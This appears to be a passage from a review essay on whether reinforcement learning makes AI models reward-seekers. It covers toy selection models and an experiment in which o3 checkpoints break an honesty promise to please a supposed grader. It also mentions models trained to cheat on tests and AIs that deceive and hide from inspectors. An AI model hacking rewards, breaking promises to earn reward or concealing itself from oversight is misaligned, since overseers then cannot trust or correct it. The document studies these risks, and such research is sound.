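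Suppose the intended goal starts with 90 times as much influence as reward-seeking. Because 2 per cent of the tests are wrong, the intended goal earns an average reward of 0.98, while reward-seeking earns 1. If each update multiplies a pattern's influence in proportion to its reward, the ratio falls to 12 to one after 100 updates and reaches one to one after 223. After 400 updates, reward-seeking leads by 36 to one. If only 1 per cent of the tests were wrong, the ratio would take 448 updates to reach one to one, and if none were wrong, it would stay at 90 to one. This forecast adds assumptions about the starting ratio, the error rate and constant rewards, and changing any of them can reverse it.

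The assumption of constant rewards is doubtful. An agent that gets caught using a crude hack early in training might never try a subtler version that would have worked. Mallen concedes that the model helps little if such accidents determine much of the outcome. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly notes that the reward only evaluates the motivations that the system tries out. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen names reflection as the model's most important omission. A capable system might think about its motivations and change them in ways that the reward it earned in training does not determine.

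### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, turns the argument about new environments into a mathematical model. The model divides a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Both kinds become more successful with practice, up to the same ceiling. The more successful kind becomes more common, and what the system learns in one environment partly carries over to others.

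A simplified rule with these features is enough to show the effect. Let p be the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, and suppose that these always succeed. The other attempts rely on habits specific to one task, and g is the amount by which their success rate falls short. For N equally similar environments, let

dp/dt = [1 + c(N − 1)] · p(1 − p)g

dg/dt = −(1 − p)g

Without the square bracket, the first line is the replicator equation. The bracket adds the updates that carry over from the other environments, and c is the fraction of each update that carries over. In the second line, practice closes the gap. Task-specific habits get less practice as reward-seeking spreads, and nothing carries over from one habit to another.

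Dividing one line by the other gives a simple result. If p starts at p₀ and the gap at g₀, reward-seeking ends with a share of

p₀ · exp(g₀[1 + c(N − 1)])

unless this exceeds 1, in which case it takes over completely. Suppose that it starts in one attempt in 1,000, that the other attempts succeed half the time, and that c is 0.5. With a single environment, the task-specific habits catch up quickly and reward-seeking ends at 0.16 per cent. With 10 environments it ends at 1.6 per cent and with 20 at 19 per cent, and with 27 or more it takes over. If it starts in one attempt in a million, it needs 55 environments.

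Every environment strengthens reward-seeking, while each habit gets practice in only one. The simulations in *Physics of RL*, which include environments that differ in difficulty and similarity, show that enough variety can make up for reward-seeking's low starting probability. When variety and starting probability are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking wins from those where the habits win. Reward-seeking can also win without an initial advantage if it improves faster with practice.

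In the calculation above, every extra environment brings extra training. Developers are more likely to have a fixed amount of computing power to divide among environments. Under the simplified rule, variety still favours reward-seeking in that case, but only up to a limit.

If the whole run lasts 20 units of training time, divided equally among the environments, reward-seeking rises from 0.1 per cent to 0.16 per cent with one environment, about 1.1 per cent with 10 and about 6 per cent with 50. With more environments, each habit gets less practice and improves less, so reward-seeking keeps its advantage for longer. However many environments there are, the run ends before reward-seeking can pass about 13 per cent, so variety alone would not be enough for it to take over in this example.

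These results depend heavily on the alternative to reward-seeking. In the toy model, the alternative is a collection of separate habits, but a disposition to do what the user asks would also apply in every environment. If that disposition generalized as well as reward-seeking does, more varied environments would strengthen both, and only the grader's mistakes would favour reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic also generalizes well, though it is unrelated to seeking reward. The argument from variety therefore explains why training might produce general motivations much better than it explains why training would produce reward-seeking in particular.

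The same commenter doubts that training would favour reward-seeking if reward-seeking relied on the same task-specific skills as everything else. The model assumes that practising a task without thinking about reward does not improve attempts that involve thinking about it. The post calls this assumption unrealistic but says that relaxing it would make reward-seeking more likely to win. The post proposes training small language models in which researchers can set the initial advantage and measure how much carries over, then checking whether reward-seeking spreads as the equations predict. Trait Selection Decomposition, Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures, has a similar aim. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified the framework empirically across RL pipelines and models.

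### How long a good start lasts

The replicator equation omits the advantage that the softmax gradient gives to behaviours that are already common, but Geodesic's toy model includes it. Geodesic uses the model to study how the outcome depends on the starting probabilities of a fixed set of behaviours with constant rewards. In one example, a faithful attempt works 80 per cent of the time and a hack always earns the reward. The hack eventually dominates, but a high starting probability for the faithful attempt can delay this for a very long time.

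Suppose the system has stopped failing in other ways, so that it either makes a faithful attempt or uses the hack. If h is the probability of the hack, the softmax gradient changes it at the rate

dh/dt = 0.4 · h²(1 − h)²

while the replicator equation gives 0.2 · h(1 − h). Under the softmax gradient, the hack takes about 270 units of training time to rise from 1 per cent to 50, and about 2,530 units if it starts at 0.1 per cent. Under the replicator equation, the corresponding times are 23 and 35. Making the hack ten times rarer therefore delays it almost tenfold under one rule but only by half under the other. Developers who hope to protect a system by improving its behaviour before RL need to know which rule is closer to their training method.

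These figures assume that training follows the exact average gradient. When Geodesic simulated training on finite samples, runs with the same starting probabilities ended in different places. Some starts that led to the faithful solution under the exact gradient could now lead to the hack, because a run might sample the hack early by chance and then learn it. The outcomes varied more with small batches and large steps.

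Geodesic does not present the toy models as evidence about language models, but it suggests experiments that would provide some. One is to teach a model a quirk that does not affect the reward, such as calling bugs "goblins" when it reasons about code, and see whether the quirk survives RL. Another is to check whether developers could tell from the first few updates which runs will go wrong, and so discard them early.

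### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

Low reward can change a system's beliefs as well as its motivations. In an example from Mallen, an agent that wants to do what its developers intend loses reward because it refuses to copy a test's wrong answer into its program. Training might make the agent care about passing the test, or it might leave the agent's motivation intact and make it believe that the developers want it to copy answers. Both versions would behave the same in training, but only the second would stop copying answers if someone convinced it that the developers disapproved.

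Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs and observing how its behaviour changes. They train two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and developers who prefer the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The more the two copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preferences, the higher the original model scores for reward-seeking.

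Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been much simpler, but a model might not believe the statements, which are false and sometimes absurd. One, for example, claims that OpenAI's leadership has a rule about which kind of loop to use. A model might also recognize that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that choice.

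The main experiment used copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved during an RL run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had explicitly promised to be honest but could complete some coding work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Saved copy | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
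|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance variation between attempts cannot explain the growth in the difference between the columns. The evidence for reward-seeking is this difference rather than the high rate of broken promises, because the late copy broke its promise nearly as often before it saw any documents as after it learned that the grader rewarded completion. Both sets of documents also made the early copy more honest, possibly by drawing attention to honesty and promises, so the percentages themselves are harder to interpret than the difference.

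Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding evaluations with supposed preferences about style, such as whether to use double quotes. The model's choices favored the grader more strongly as RL continued, although the size of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the model's choices changed much less over the run. If the model had simply become better at learning from documents, its choices should have changed in both cases.

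A further experiment tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with and without training that taught it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points with the training and 33 without. This fits the prediction that a faulty reward favours motivations aimed at the grader, and it shows that the method can detect models that have learned to cheat.

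The results support the forecast that RL can increase reward-seeking, but they do not identify the cause. The o3 checkpoints came from a single run, and the later ones had received more RL, so the trend cannot show whether variety matters. A schemer that pleases the grader to gain influence later would also count as reward-seeking on this measure.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, which means rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. The replication was a project for a training course, and it used a different model with a different RL run. It therefore does not refute the finding about o3, but it does count against the idea that this kind of RL always makes a model a reward-seeker.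 Vigji also published the code, the documents and every test result, so others can look for faults in the experiment.

The toy models are compatible with both results. In the example above, reward-seeking stayed at 1.6 per cent with 10 environments and took over with 27, so a supporter of the theory could say that Olmo's training was not varied enough. That explanation would be more convincing if someone had first measured how much reward-seeking helps Olmo and how well it carries over between environments, and then predicted no effect.

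Measuring reward-seeking accurately would not show developers how to reduce it. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) uses the framework of *Physics of RL* to examine two proposed remedies. One is inoculation prompting. When a model exploits a faulty test, this is supposed to make the resulting update strengthen obedience instead of reward-seeking. Puria warns that it might strengthen reward-seeking anyway and merely tie it to particular features of the training environment.

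The other remedy is to remove information about graders from the training data. A model that knows less about specific environments would be less likely to recognize them as chances to score highly. But Puria opposes removing general knowledge about grading for now. Models tend to take automated graders' criteria literally, and they may limit this habit to graded tasks because they can recognize such graders. Without that knowledge, they might start to take people's requests literally too. Puria doesn't consider this the most likely outcome, but uses it to show how an intervention could go wrong while so little is known about what motivates these models.

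### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will favour selfish AIs. This argument concerns the spread of whole systems, so it needs assumptions about markets and governments as well as about training. It adds to selection theory the premise that selfish systems spread faster. Hendrycks supports this premise by arguing that competition will push companies and armed forces to give AIs more and more control, and that AIs that deceive others and gain power will do well in such conditions.

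Suppose 1 per cent of AI systems are selfish and people adopt selfish ones 10 per cent more often in each round of copying. After 48 rounds, about half of the systems are selfish. Now suppose inspectors also withdraw 20 per cent of the selfish systems in each round. The selfish systems' relative growth factor becomes 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and they almost disappear. The Price equation holds in both cases. Inspectors need to withdraw only a little over 9 per cent of selfish systems per round to stop them from spreading.

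The second case resembles Boudry and Friederich's objection, in which they compare developers to breeders selecting for docility. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reply that breeders of AI can judge only behaviour, which corresponds to a third case. If some selfish systems hide better than others and inspectors catch only 5 per cent of these better hiders per round, the hiders' growth factor is 1.045 and they reach half the population in about 104 rounds. Inspection would then have selected for concealment. This requires that such systems already exist or arise by modification, and that the inspectors do not improve in the meantime.

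*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) cites a result by Lo and Zhao that states the condition more generally. In a population, aligned behaviour that carries a disadvantage gives way to less aligned variants unless selection keeps rewarding it. Whether this supports Hendrycks depends on how much aligned behaviour disadvantages the people who choose AIs. A company has good reason to drop an assistant that deceives the company's staff, so selection may keep rewarding honesty towards them. But the company may profit from an assistant that misleads its competitors or the public. Breeders have produced dogs that are gentle with their owners and attack strangers, and customers could similarly select AIs that are honest with them and deceive others.

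The argument also depends on new systems inheriting selfishness from old ones. If developers retrained every new model so thoroughly that its predecessor's motives had no effect on its own, the transmission term would cancel the effects of selection, as it does for beetles whose colour does not depend on their parents. Selection could still act on the developers, since those who spent less on such retraining might sell cheaper or faster systems and gain customers. The inherited trait would then be a company's way of training its models.

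As remedies, Hendrycks proposes designing the motives of AIs carefully, restricting what they can do and building institutions that encourage cooperation. Cooperation matters most where safety precautions put a developer at a disadvantage. The disadvantage disappears if every developer takes the same precautions, but a single developer that abandons them gains an advantage.
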